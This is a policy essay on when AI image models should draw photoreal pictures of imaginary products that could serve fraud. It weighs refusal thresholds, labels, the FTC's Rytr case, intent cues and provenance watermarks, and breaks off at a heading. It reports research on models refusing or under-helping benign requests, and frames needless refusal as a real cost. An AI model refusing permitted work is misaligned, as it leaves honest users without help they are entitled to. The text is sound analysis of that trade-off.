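Askell and colleagues list eight factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves. Four are measurable in principle: how likely the harm is, how much difference the model's help makes, how severe the harm is, and how many people it affects. The others are whether the model is the proximate cause, whether the people affected consented, how responsible the model is (less so if somebody lied to it), and how vulnerable those involved are. Claude should also never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

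In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this list but finds it very vague about how to balance the factors against each other, and admits he has no answer either. Simple arithmetic gives a partial answer for the four measurable factors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten of the thousand people who send the kettle request are planning fraud, so the base rate, f, is 1%. Let B, the average benefit to an honest requester of getting the picture instead of a refusal, be $5, roughly the value of the time it would take to get a similar picture elsewhere. Let H, the total harm that one successful fraud does to everybody it hurts, be $2,000. Let the uplift, u, be 0.05, which means 95% of the harm would have happened anyway, perhaps because the fraudster would have stolen a photograph from a real shop.

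If the model draws the kettle, the 990 honest requesters gain $4,950 in total. The ten frauds cost their victims $20,000, but only 5% of that, or $1,000, depends on the model's picture, so drawing the kettle does more good than harm. If the uplift were 0.5 instead of 0.05, $10,000 of the loss would depend on the picture, and refusing would be better.

In general, drawing the picture beats refusing when

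(1 − f)B > f·u·H

The left side is the expected benefit of one request and the right side is its expected harm. Solving for f gives the base rate at which the two are equal:

f* = B / (B + uH)

With the invented figures, f* is 5/105, or about 4.8%. With an uplift of 0.5, it is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. Equivalently, it takes uH/B honest requesters to make up for one fraudster, which is 20 in the first case and 200 in the second.

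Askell and colleagues write that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others, while other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking mean ill. The same arithmetic covers both cases. The first occurs when uH is about a million times B. The second occurs when uH is smaller than B, because f* is then above one half.

Benefits and harms have to be measured per request. If a fraudster sends 200 requests for versions of an advertisement for one fake kettle, and the fraud does $2,000 of harm, the harm per request is $10. Similarly, a designer who compares ten handles and rejects nine gets less benefit from each picture. The rule also treats every planned fraud as a success, so if only one in four succeeds, H should be a quarter as large.

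### When a label does better

A visible label gives up a little of the benefit to prevent some of the harm. Let c be what the label costs an honest requester, and r the share of the picture's harm that it prevents. Labelling beats drawing the same picture without a label when

f·r·u·H > (1 − f)c

For example, suppose the label causes a designer 50 cents' worth of annoyance and prevents a fifth of the harm. (These figures are also invented, not taken from experiments on how labels affect viewers.) The best of the three responses then depends on the base rate as follows.

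| Uplift | Draw without a label | Draw with a label | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | f below 2.4% | f from 2.4% to 5.3% | f above 5.3% |
| 0.5 | f below 0.25% | f from 0.25% to 0.56% | f above 0.56% |

The label makes refusal slightly less attractive, since the labelled picture does less harm than the unlabelled one. A label can be the best of the three responses only if r is greater than c/B, meaning that it prevents a larger share of the harm than the share of the benefit it destroys. Here it prevents 20% of the harm and destroys 10% of the benefit, so it meets this condition. If fraudsters cropped off nearly every label and r fell to 5%, no base rate would justify one, because the plain picture would be better at low base rates and refusal would be better at high ones.

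This condition doesn't contain f, u or H, which are the hardest quantities to estimate. It also favours an invisible mark even if the mark prevents very little harm, because c is close to zero when the designer never sees the mark.

### Which numbers are missing

The shopping surveys and complaint counts don't supply any of these numbers. To estimate f, someone would have to take a random sample of requests for photoreal imaginary products and find out where the pictures ended up. Image companies usually don't see the shop pages and marketplaces don't see the requests, so they would probably have to work together.

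H is slightly easier to estimate. The robe and Christmas tree cases show what one shopper can lose, but nobody reported how many other people the same pictures fooled. An advertisement that took $50 from each of 100 people would do $5,000 of harm, which would lower the threshold from 4.8% to 2.0% at an uplift of 0.05.

How much the model helps a fraudster is probably the hardest thing to estimate, because it depends on what the fraudster would have done without the picture. A company could start refusing one kind of request and see whether that kind of fraud declines. If the fraudsters move to another model within a week and take just as much money, the first model's help made little difference. The benefit to honest customers is easier to estimate, because a company can ask them what they would lose if it refused their requests, or watch how many go elsewhere after a refusal.

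Without good estimates, we can't use the rule to decide whether the model should draw the kettle, but it does show where people disagree. Two people could agree that 1% of requests come from fraudsters and still choose opposite policies, because one thinks a stolen photograph would serve a fraudster almost as well as a generated image and the other doesn't.

### Knowingly helping some fraudsters

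Adding up benefits and harms may be the wrong way to decide. If 1% of the people asking are fraudsters, a company that draws the kettle for a million people knows it is helping about 10,000 fraudsters. Helping everyone else may not excuse that, just as driving neighbours to the shops doesn't excuse driving a burglar to a house.

The driver, though, knows which passenger is the burglar. The image company is more like Askell and colleagues' example of a locksmith who teaches a lockpicking class. The teacher may be sure that a burglar will enrol eventually without having reason to suspect any particular student. But once a student asks how to open the neighbour's back door by Friday, the teacher should stop. Similarly, Askell and colleagues write that Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who wants to kill their sister with it.

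The rule gives the same answer about the sister. Almost nobody with an innocent purpose writes that request, so f is close to one and there are hardly any benefits to add up. The hard case is when the company knows only the proportion.

People who think helping a fraudster is worse than failing to help a designer can multiply the harm by a weight, w, so that f* becomes B/(B + wuH). A weight of ten lowers the first threshold from 4.8% to 0.5%, as if the uplift were ten times higher. It seems more reasonable to argue about the size of the weight than to make it infinite. People who think no benefit could ever excuse the help would need an infinite weight, and they would have to refuse any request that even one fraudster might send. The same rule would prohibit lockpicking classes, colour printers and most cameras.

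A fraudster who lies about the purpose also takes on part of the blame. Askell and colleagues think most people would accept this when somebody gives Claude false context to get help. The lie is a reason to lower w but not H, because the shopper still loses just as much.

### The Rytr case

American regulators had a similar argument about a tool that wrote reviews. Rytr is an AI writing service with more than 40 functions, and from April 2021 one of them generated customer reviews. The user chose a tone and typed a few keywords. According to the FTC's 2024 *Complaint*, one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr returned a review in the voice of a dog owner who said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

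The FTC accused Rytr both of giving its users the means to deceive shoppers and of an unfair practice. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test is close to comparing (1 − f)B with f·u·H. The FTC majority saw almost no benefit, asserting that the review tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

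Its main evidence was the number of reviews some subscribers had generated. Twenty-four had each generated more than 10,000. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another made more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate so many. Consumer Reports (2024), an American consumer organisation, supported stronger enforcement in general terms, telling the FTC that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that tolerate such reviews, face too few consequences.

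Two of the five commissioners dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since anyone can use these to write a lie. He compared Rytr to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court had allowed even though its owners could use it to copy television programmes illegally. In his view, the supplier of a tool with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. But he wrote that he might have agreed with the majority if the tool really had no legitimate use.

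Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the majority hadn't weighed the benefits to honest reviewers. She suggested that even a wrong detail in a draft could be useful, since a dog owner who reads that the shampoo reduces shedding may remember that the shedding got worse, and write that instead. This view seems generous, given that one subscriber used the tool 83,000 times. Her much stronger objection was that the FTC hadn't identified any Rytr review that had been posted, so it had shown only that people could do harm with the tool.

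Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC issued an order banning it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. A year later, on December 22, 2025, the agency set the order aside by a vote of 2–0. By then Ferguson was its chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* names three situations in which a supplier may be liable for a customer's deception:

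- It supplies deceptive marketing material to a seller, who uses it on consumers.
- It supplies a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use what it supplies to deceive people.

The FTC concluded that its complaint against Rytr had not fitted any of them. It also concluded that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, had told the agency to look for such burdens in its past orders. No court ruled on the dispute, and Rytr consented both to the order and to its removal. The reversal therefore reflects the views of the present commissioners, and later ones could disagree.

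Under the reasoning of December 2025, a general image model that draws the bare kettle is probably safe from the FTC. A service that advertised "lifelike customer photos of products you don't have" would be much closer to inherently deceptive. The policy statement on AI that the FTC proposed in July 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because it is about AI companies that misrepresent how accurate, objective or reliable their systems are, according to National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Policy Statement* (2026).

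But a developer can be more careful than the law requires. The subscriber records are also useful for choosing a policy, because a policy has to treat people alike only when the context is the same, and the context can include an account's history. Rytr let subscribers with an unlimited plan generate any number of reviews, although few people have used 10,000 products well enough to review them. A limit on reviews would hardly have affected honest users. Limits are less suitable for product pictures, because an honest company may want thousands of them.

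### "They would use another model"

A company is partly right to argue that a fraudster it refuses will go elsewhere, but the argument leaves out the combined effect of several companies' choices. Suppose five companies run models that draw kettles equally well. Each reasons that a fraudster it refused would go to one of the other four, so its own uplift is close to zero, and each draws the kettle. All five may be correct about their own uplift, yet the fraudster might have done much worse if all five had refused.

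The designer can go to another model just as easily, which is why B was only $5 in the example. If every company refused, the designer would have to pay someone to make the picture by hand or do without it, and the loss might be $20. With an uplift of 0.5, f* would then be 20/1,020, or about 2.0%. That is lower than the 4.8% for one company acting alone, but higher than the 0.5% that comes from raising the uplift and leaving B at $5.

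An agreement among the companies couldn't cover every model. Some image generators are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computer. Stability AI released one, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. Users can remove any checks that come with such a model, and no company can recall the copies. How much the big services add to fraud therefore depends on how much better their pictures are, or how much easier they are to make, than those from open-weight models. The difference may be small for a plain kettle on a white background and larger for consistent pictures of the same kettle from five angles.

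Askell and colleagues also don't treat availability as decisive. They want Claude to hesitate over a request for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could find them elsewhere. They base this on Claude's character rather than on the consequences. A developer might likewise decline to make a fake customer snapshot simply because it doesn't want to be in that business. That is a respectable reason, but it doesn't show that refusing protects anybody.

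### Shoppers who gain nothing

The $4,950 gain in the example goes to designers and other honest requesters, while the $1,000 loss falls on shoppers, most of whom have never requested such an image. Economists call a change like this a Kaldor–Hicks improvement because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, though in practice nobody compensates them. The shoppers also didn't agree to the risk, and losing $200 may hurt a poor household more than gaining $5 each helps forty designers.

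Counting the shoppers' losses double would lower the first threshold from 4.8% to 2.4%. A better remedy is to prefer responses that place the burden on the people who benefit. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. The client pays for a fire door that may protect the neighbours. Similarly, a label slightly inconveniences the designer and protects the shopper, which is a reason to use one even when the two sides of the labelling inequality are about equal.

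Card refunds and marketplace moderators also reduce H by protecting shoppers, and Askell and colleagues tell Claude that it needn't act as if it were the last line of defence. But a developer should count only protection that works, and Vinted's moderation of the dropshipped clothes mostly failed.

### The snapshot, the purifier and the car seat

The bare kettle may well fall below the threshold, but the casual snapshot for a shop listing is harder to justify. An honest seller who has the kettle can photograph it with a phone, so the benefit is perhaps $1. Much of the image's persuasiveness comes from the blur and clutter, so the uplift is perhaps 0.5. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about one request in a thousand, and the wording may also suggest a higher base rate.

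The crowdfunding request shows a gap in the rule. The base rate covers only people who are planning fraud, so it leaves out someone who sincerely means to build the water purifier, even though their picture may also mislead backers. The harm from honest mistakes has to be counted separately. A label should work unusually well here, because a sincere person has little reason to crop it off.

The threshold is much lower for the child car seat because the possible harm is more severe. A seller who ships nothing can't injure a child with the seat, but one who ships a cheap, untested seat to a parent who trusted the certification mark can. Suppose one such fraud in 200 leads to a child's death, and we value preventing a death at $10 million. This adds $50,000 to the average harm, making H $52,000. With the same $5 benefit and the same uplift of 0.05, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.19%, or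 about one request in 520. These figures are invented too, and someone who finds it wrong to put a price on a child's life will want an even lower threshold. Askell and colleagues also include reversibility in their account of severity, and a death can't be reversed the way a bank can refund the price of a kettle.

Using the most likely base rate instead of the average is dangerous when the threshold is this low. Someone might be 90% sure that only 0.01% of car seat requests come from fraudsters, but think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 2%. The weighted average is 0.21%, which is above the threshold, even though the most likely figure is far below it.

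Instead of drawing the seat as requested or refusing, the model could draw it with a blank panel in place of the certification mark. A designer who wants to judge the seat's shape loses very little, say $1, and can add the mark once the seat passes its tests. A fraudster can paste a mark into the blank space with ordinary editing software, so the change might prevent only half the harm. Even so, the altered picture would be better than both the full picture and a refusal for any base rate between about 0.08% and 0.31%.

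## Inferring intent from wording and context

A response policy has to treat people alike only when their requests and contexts are the same. If the wording or context distinguished designers from fraudsters, the model could draw the kettle for the designers and refuse the fraudsters. Developers often describe this as working out the requester's intent, but "intent" can mean at least four things, most of which the system can't observe.

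### Four things called intent

The request shows which picture the requester wants. For example, a designer who wants a brushed steel kettle with a long curved spout has to say so, because the model couldn't draw it otherwise.

The stated purpose is what the requester says the picture is for, such as a pitch to the product team. Many requests don't include one, and when one does, the purpose given may not be the real one.

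The system cannot observe what the requester plans to do with the picture, and sometimes the requester has hardly any plan. A person who invents kettles for fun may have none, and may decide a month later to start a company or to cheat people.

Somebody else may also end up using the file. The marketing colleague who copied the kettle from the slide to the shop page had a purpose the designer didn't know about and so couldn't have disclosed.

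Researchers who grade language models on intent often judge it only from the wording of the prompt. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers had a reasoning model read only the prompts and sort them into benign, malicious and "dual-use", which means seemingly legitimate but possibly harmful depending on the details. The researchers admit that intent is "relatively subjective" and that their classifier leaned towards suspicion. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive chatbots' safety limits, pairs each question with a harmless motive and a malicious one. In one pair, a camper and someone with a malicious motive ask how to make fire without matches in exactly the same words, so a classifier that reads only the prompt has to give both the same label.

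OpenAI trained its image safety monitor to reason about "prompt intent", but the monitor has the same problem with the kettle. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the monitor judges intent correctly. It designed all the prompts in its published safety tests for Images 2.5 to produce forbidden pictures, so the results can't show how many honest designers the monitor would mistake for fraudsters.

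### What a cue is worth

A cue is anything the system can observe that is more common in fraudulent requests than in honest ones. When fraud is rare, even a good cue flags mostly honest requests.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 people ask for photoreal pictures of imaginary products and 100 of them plan to commit fraud. One cue, such as a request that the picture look like a customer's snapshot, appears in half of the fraudulent requests and 5% of the honest ones.

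| | Cue present | Cue absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

The cue is ten times as common among the fraudsters as among honest users, yet 495 of the 545 flagged requests, or 91%, are honest. Before anyone looks for the cue, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. Multiplying by the factor of ten, called the likelihood ratio, gives odds of 10 to 99 for a flagged request, which is a 9.2% chance of fraud. For an unflagged request the chance is about 0.5%, and half of the fraudsters are in that group.

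Whether a system should refuse 545 people when 91% of them are honest depends on the stakes. With the first set of kettle figures ($5 of benefit, $2,000 of harm and an uplift of 0.05), refusing everyone with the cue costs honest people $2,475 and saves victims $5,000, assuming the refused fraudsters give up. If more than about half of the fraudsters get the picture on a second try, while the honest requesters go elsewhere, refusing does more harm than good.

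A visible label reduces the cost of mistakes. With the same 50-cent label, labelling the 545 flagged pictures costs about $250 and prevents $1,000 of harm, while labelling all 10,000 would cost $4,950 and prevent only $2,000 of harm. The cue is therefore useful for deciding which pictures to label, even though it is usually wrong about the person's intent.

Asking the 545 people what their pictures are for would do very little to identify the fraudsters. If 98% of the honest requesters and 90% of the fraudsters named a harmless purpose, the chance of fraud among those who did would be 8.5%, compared with 9.2% before the question.

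Combining cues can help a great deal if they are independent. Two independent cues, each as good as this one, would appear together in 25 fraudulent requests and about 25 honest ones, so about half of the requests flagged by both would be fraudulent. But blur, flash glare and a cluttered counter are all typical of phone snapshots, so a requester who wants one probably wants the others. A system that treated them as independent would greatly overestimate the chance of fraud.

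### Where the evidence comes from

A request to "make it look as though a customer took it" is more worrying than one for "studio lighting". But a design team may want to see whether a kettle looks out of place in a messy kitchen, and a film's art department may need a snapshot to put on a character's phone.

Small changes in wording can also affect a model's response for no good reason. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 115 sets of text requests. Each set had a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. The sets covered seven kinds of harm, including fraud and deception. A response scored 0 if it was unsafe and otherwise up to 1 for helpfulness.

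The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56, and the average for all 20 models was 0.42. A perfect score was not realistic, because a malicious request leaves little room for useful help. Models did worse on ambiguous requests than on benign ones mainly because they gave unsafe help rather than withheld too much. They also behaved differently when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Another language model did the grading, and none of the tasks involved drawing a product, but an image service that infers intent from phrasing may well be just as inconsistent.

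A real brand or certification mark is a different kind of evidence because it stays in the picture. Every later viewer will see the retailer's name on the robe, whatever the requester intended. But there are plausible innocent reasons to include one. A clothing supplier might be pitching the robe to the retailer, and a car seat designer has to check that the certification mark fits on the shell. So the name or mark is fairly weak evidence of the requester's intent, but strong evidence of how someone could misuse the picture.

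Earlier messages in the conversation may be better evidence of intent than the request itself. Somebody who has just spent an hour discussing wall thickness and tooling costs is probably designing a kettle, since few fraudsters would go to that trouble for one picture. Somebody who has been asking how fake shops operate looks more suspicious, but may have lost money to one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it for scams, so a conversation about fraud is weak evidence that the user is a fraudster.

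An operator can supply context that the user leaves out, as when a design software firm tells the model that its customers draw products that don't exist yet. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written statement of how its models should behave, an operator's instructions outrank a user's. But this ranking only determines whose instructions the model follows, and it applies even if the operator is dishonest. OpenAI also notes that the model can't tell whether the operator is also the only user. An instruction to make every picture "look like a customer's own photo" would be alarming in a tool for creating sales listings, unless the tool worked only on photographs of goods that its sellers had in stock.

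Uploaded images can support a requester's story. If someone asks for a product shot of a kettle, a photograph of it suggests that the kettle exists, and an engineering drawing suggests a design project. A request to change the logo on a photograph of a rival's kettle looks like the start of a fake listing, but a designer might want the same edit to show colleagues how their brand would look on that shape. Uploaded paperwork deserves less trust, because image models can generate that too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters who posed as lawyers and used the company's models to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

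### Patterns across an account

Several requests from one account can reveal a fraud that no single request would. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or part of a crime. To avoid disrupting ordinary users, it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange by itself. Between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scammers, hackers and propagandists.

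Besides the fake lawyers, the February 2026 report describes a scam operation that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", which ran a fake dating service aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to make the service's logo and a portrait of a nonexistent receptionist. A monitor would have had little reason to block either picture. But the network also used OpenAI's models to write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final payment. At least one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one operator. It thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, although its main evidence for the scale is what the scammers typed.

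Evidence from other companies also helps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Its members had generated images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. Some victims received their messages on WhatsApp, so it could see part of the fraud that OpenAI couldn't. A marketplace that noticed a suspicious kettle listing could help similarly.

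None of these cases involved a shop selling imaginary products, and account patterns may work less well for detecting one. The scam networks left long records because they used ChatGPT for translation and office work. A seller who works alone and asks for six pictures of a kettle leaves a much shorter record. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from them how many frauds it missed. A ban based on account patterns comes after the account has made some of its pictures, so it does more to prevent the next fraud than the current one.

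An honest user's account can look strange as well. An advertising agency might use a single account to work for nine brands and write in three languages.

### Who the mistakes fall on

A system's mistakes may fall mostly on a few groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,900 honest requests in the example come from small sellers. They have no studio and know that their customers like pictures that look homemade, so the cue appears in 250 of their requests. It appears in only 245 of the other 8,900. The overall mistake rate is still 5%, but small sellers make up a tenth of the honest requesters and account for half of the mistakes. They may also have new accounts and no company website.

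People writing in a second language face a related problem, since they might ask for a "fake photo of my product" and mean a mock-up. Uppaal and colleagues did not test second-language writing, but if models respond differently to fluent paraphrases of the same request, they may well do so with clumsy ones. OpenAI reports its image safety results by policy area, not by language or type of customer, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem is.

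Some account-level evidence is closely tied to where people live. In a case unrelated to shopping, OpenAI concluded that a set of accounts probably originated in China. The users wrote in Chinese, were active mostly during mainland business hours, and used VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. These facts are reasonable evidence of location, but they would be very poor evidence of shopping fraud because an honest kettle designer in Shenzhen could match all of them.

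The best protection against misjudging intent is to let weak cues trigger only mild responses. An unnecessary label harms a small seller much less than losing an account. It also helps to rely on things in the picture, such as a retailer's name, because a rule about those applies equally to a large company and to someone selling from home.

### Assuming best intentions

OpenAI's published rules strongly favour trusting users. The October 2025 Model Spec tells models to "assume best intentions" when a request is ambiguous and at least some reasonable readings are acceptable. A model should presume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. If a shopkeeper asks which common shoplifting methods to look out for, the model should describe them, although a thief could use the same list. OpenAI admits that this isn't ideal, but thinks it would be impractical to withhold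 everything that somebody could misuse. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list no changes to this principle.

The model should refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information in another context, because helping would endorse the plan. One of OpenAI's examples is a question about the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should do the calculation if that is all the person asks, since it is ordinary geometry, but refuse if the person wants the figure in order to buy enough explosives. It should never ask whether the person means to build the bomb, because OpenAI forbids the model from asking about intent in order to decide whether to help.

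OpenAI writes that scams are hard to address through a model's behaviour "because they are about how content is used after it is generated". It deals with them mainly at what it calls the system level, which includes monitoring and action against accounts.

Leaving fraud detection to the rest of the system makes sense when a request asks only for a picture of a kettle, because nothing in the request suggests fraud. But this protects shoppers only if the rest of the system catches the fraud, and account-level detection is probably weakest for small sellers with little account history. OpenAI classes the misuse of shoplifting tips as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". That may be a fair way to divide the blame, but it doesn't help a shopper who has lost $200 on robes that don't exist.

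The principle also applies only when no other rule forbids the response, so a model doesn't have to draw everything an honest person might want. A developer could assume that everyone who asks for a picture of a car seat is honest and still have a separate rule against certification marks on untested products.

### "It's for a mock-up"

The best reason to believe the purposes people state is that doubting them hurts many honest people. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on 398 questions that sounded harmful but had innocent purposes, such as how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, asked by someone taking a marketing course. For each question, they made a checklist of the harmless information the person needed, with 18 items on average. Depending on the model, answers covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist when the model saw only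 the question, and 25.1% to 72.1% when it also saw the purpose.

GPT-5.4 was able to give more help without becoming much more harmful. Its coverage doubled from 31% to 63%, while its average harmfulness score rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Zheng and colleagues designed the experiment so that every stated purpose was true, but the models had only the words to go on, so a liar who typed the same sentence would have received the same help. Economists call such a message cheap talk, because anyone can send it and the listener can't check it. If "for a mock-up" unlocked pictures that the model would otherwise refuse to make, fraudsters would soon learn to type it, and the phrase would become about as common in their requests as in honest ones.

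OpenAI recognises the problem in its rules on political persuasion. If a user asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate, it may give him general arguments but not ones tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

If a user writes "I'll take the orders and never ship", the model should take it seriously, because hardly any honest person would write that, although a novelist might. A stated harmless purpose is much weaker evidence and should change the model's estimate of the user's intent very little, because a dishonest user could claim one too.

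A user's explanation can affect what the model draws without the model having to work out whether it is true. If a user says that a robe with a retailer's name on it is only a mock-up, the model can put "SAMPLE DESIGN" on the label instead of the name. This should suit a user who told the truth, and it makes the picture less useful to one who lied.

### Questions that change the picture

A clarifying question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different pictures. "What is this for?" is therefore not worth asking if the model would draw the same kettle unless the user admitted to planning fraud. A recorded lie would probably add little to the developer's case for banning the account later, because OpenAI forbids fraud whatever people say beforehand, and a shop page selling kettles that don't exist is much better evidence than an old chat message.

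For the snapshot request, the model could ask, "Do you have one of these kettles? If so, I can improve a photo you upload." An honest seller with stock gets a better picture of the actual kettle. A seller without one has no genuine photo to upload, and if they steal one, a reverse image search might expose it. OpenAI's ban on questions about intent shouldn't rule this out, because the question is about what to draw.

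The model shouldn't ask a question when it can make a sensible guess. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions and, when a request is unclear, to make a safe guess where possible and state their assumptions. This also suits software that requests images overnight, when no one may be available to answer. If a request for a robe doesn't say what is on the label, the model can leave the label blank and include a note saying so.

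Explanations given later in a conversation help honest users but make the model's answers somewhat less safe. Zheng and colleagues also simulated 5,970 conversations in which a user followed up on the first answer, either by explaining the innocent purpose or by only complaining, rephrasing the question or making small talk. GPT-5.4 eventually covered 65% of the checklist with an explanation and 43% without one. Its worst answer in each conversation averaged 2.7 for harmfulness with an explanation and 2.1 without. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, covered 75% with an explanation, but its harmfulness reached 3.9, just below the score of 4 at which the researchers count an answer as harmful.

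If an explanation doesn't settle the matter, it is better to change the task than to do the original one vaguely. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe surprisingly often, because an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a weak point or a strategy. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and did that task concretely were unsafe much less often. For a product picture, the vague answer might be a slightly less realistic robe that still carries the retailer's name, while the safer task would be to make a fully realistic robe with an invented name.

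### The bare kettle, the snapshot and the robe

A request for a kettle image that doesn't state a purpose contains no sign of bad intent, because plenty of honest people don't explain themselves to software. If the model asked, nearly everyone would name a harmless purpose and it would draw the same picture. The model should draw the kettle, as it would if the user had said the image was for a pitch.

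The snapshot for a shop listing is different because the requester says how they will use it. It is unclear whether the seller has any kettles, but assuming the best intentions doesn't help much, because a made-up snapshot would mislead shoppers even if the seller had a box of them. The model should offer to work from a real photograph. If there isn't one, it can draw the kettle as an obvious studio rendering. If the requester had asked for the same blurry kettle without mentioning a shop, the style alone would be a weak cue, and at most a reason to add a label.

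When a user asks for the robe with the chain's name on the label, the model can't tell whether they are a supplier pitching to the chain or somebody who wants to use its reputation. It can draw the robe with a blank label or an invented name, which still lets the supplier show the chain's buyers the colour, cut and plush. If the chain wants its name on the label, it could use a business account that the developer has verified. A claim in the prompt or the operator's instructions that the user works for the chain shouldn't be enough.

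## Invisible provenance marks and what they can prove

When the marketing colleague copied the kettle picture to the shop page, no explanation went with it. Developers add provenance marks so that the file at least shows that AI was involved. OpenAI's system adds the same marks to a designer's kettle picture and a fraudster's, so they don't help the model choose between the two and can only be useful later, when somebody reads them.

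### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose standard is also called C2PA. A provenance record under the standard is called a manifest. According to the technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

The assertions are statements about the file. The specification has 20 standard kinds (C2PA, 2025), and developers can define others. Two are compulsory. One lists actions, which for the kettle would include OpenAI's software creating the picture. The other ties the record to this particular file, usually with a hash, a short number that software computes from the file's contents. If anyone changes a single pixel, the hash changes too.

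OpenAI's software then gathers the assertions into the claim and signs it with a secret key. The signature comes with a certificate in OpenAI's name, issued by an authority that vouches for the company. Websites prove their identity to browsers in much the same way.

A program that reads the record recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. It then checks that nobody has altered the record since OpenAI signed it, and that the certificate traces back to C2PA's list of trusted authorities. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide to the company's checking service for developers, lists four possible results: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. A "valid" record is presumably intact but from a signer outside the trusted list, so it deserves much less weight than a "trusted" one.

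The record is easy to lose because it sits in the file beside the pixels. A screenshot saves only what is on the screen, so it leaves the record out. A website that shrinks the kettle picture writes a new file and may not copy the record into it. If the site does copy the old record, the hash no longer matches and the record becomes invalid. A careful site could avoid this by signing a new record that lists the original picture as an "ingredient", but it doesn't have to. People therefore often lose these records without meaning to.

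### A signal in the pixels

SynthID puts the mark in the picture itself, so a screenshot of the kettle copies the mark too. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built it from two neural networks. After an image model has drawn the kettle, an encoder adds the mark by changing the pixels very slightly. Later, a decoder examines a picture and computes a score for whether the mark is there, without needing the original.

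The researchers train the two networks together. In simplified form, they look for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random everyday edit such as a crop, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark after an edit, and the second for detecting a mark in an unmarked picture. The function d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept.

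A larger ε would make the mark easier to find but might leave visible specks on the steel. Google DeepMind asked human raters to look for such flaws, collecting 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones for each system it compared. Plain pictures are among the hardest to mark because they have little texture to hide a signal in. A kettle on a white background has a lot of empty space, though the texture of the walnut and brushed steel probably helps.

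Someone also has to choose the score above which a picture counts as marked. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with most unmarked photographs below 20 and most marked pictures above 80. A marked picture of a kettle that several websites have compressed might score 45. A threshold of 40 would catch it but also flag a few unmarked photographs that happen to score 42, while a threshold of 60 would avoid those false detections but miss the kettle. Gowal and colleagues also describe a detector that can abstain when a score is inconclusive.

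A test of the SynthID version for outside partners used 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits, including crops, rotations, filters, noise and compression. At the chosen threshold, about 0.1% of unmarked pictures caused a false alarm. With each edit at its harshest setting, the decoder found 99.72% of the marks, while the best rival system found 83.37%. Combinations of harsh edits were the most difficult, but the decoder found 98.06% of those marks. A marketplace that scanned ten million genuine photographs at a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. It would want a stricter threshold and would have to accept missing more marks.

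The mark can also carry a message, or payload, of 136 bits in this version. Google uses payloads to tell apart the models and companies that share the system. Longer payloads are harder to recover after editing, so designers have to balance the length of the payload against how well it survives and how visible the mark is.

### Fingerprints that the developer keeps

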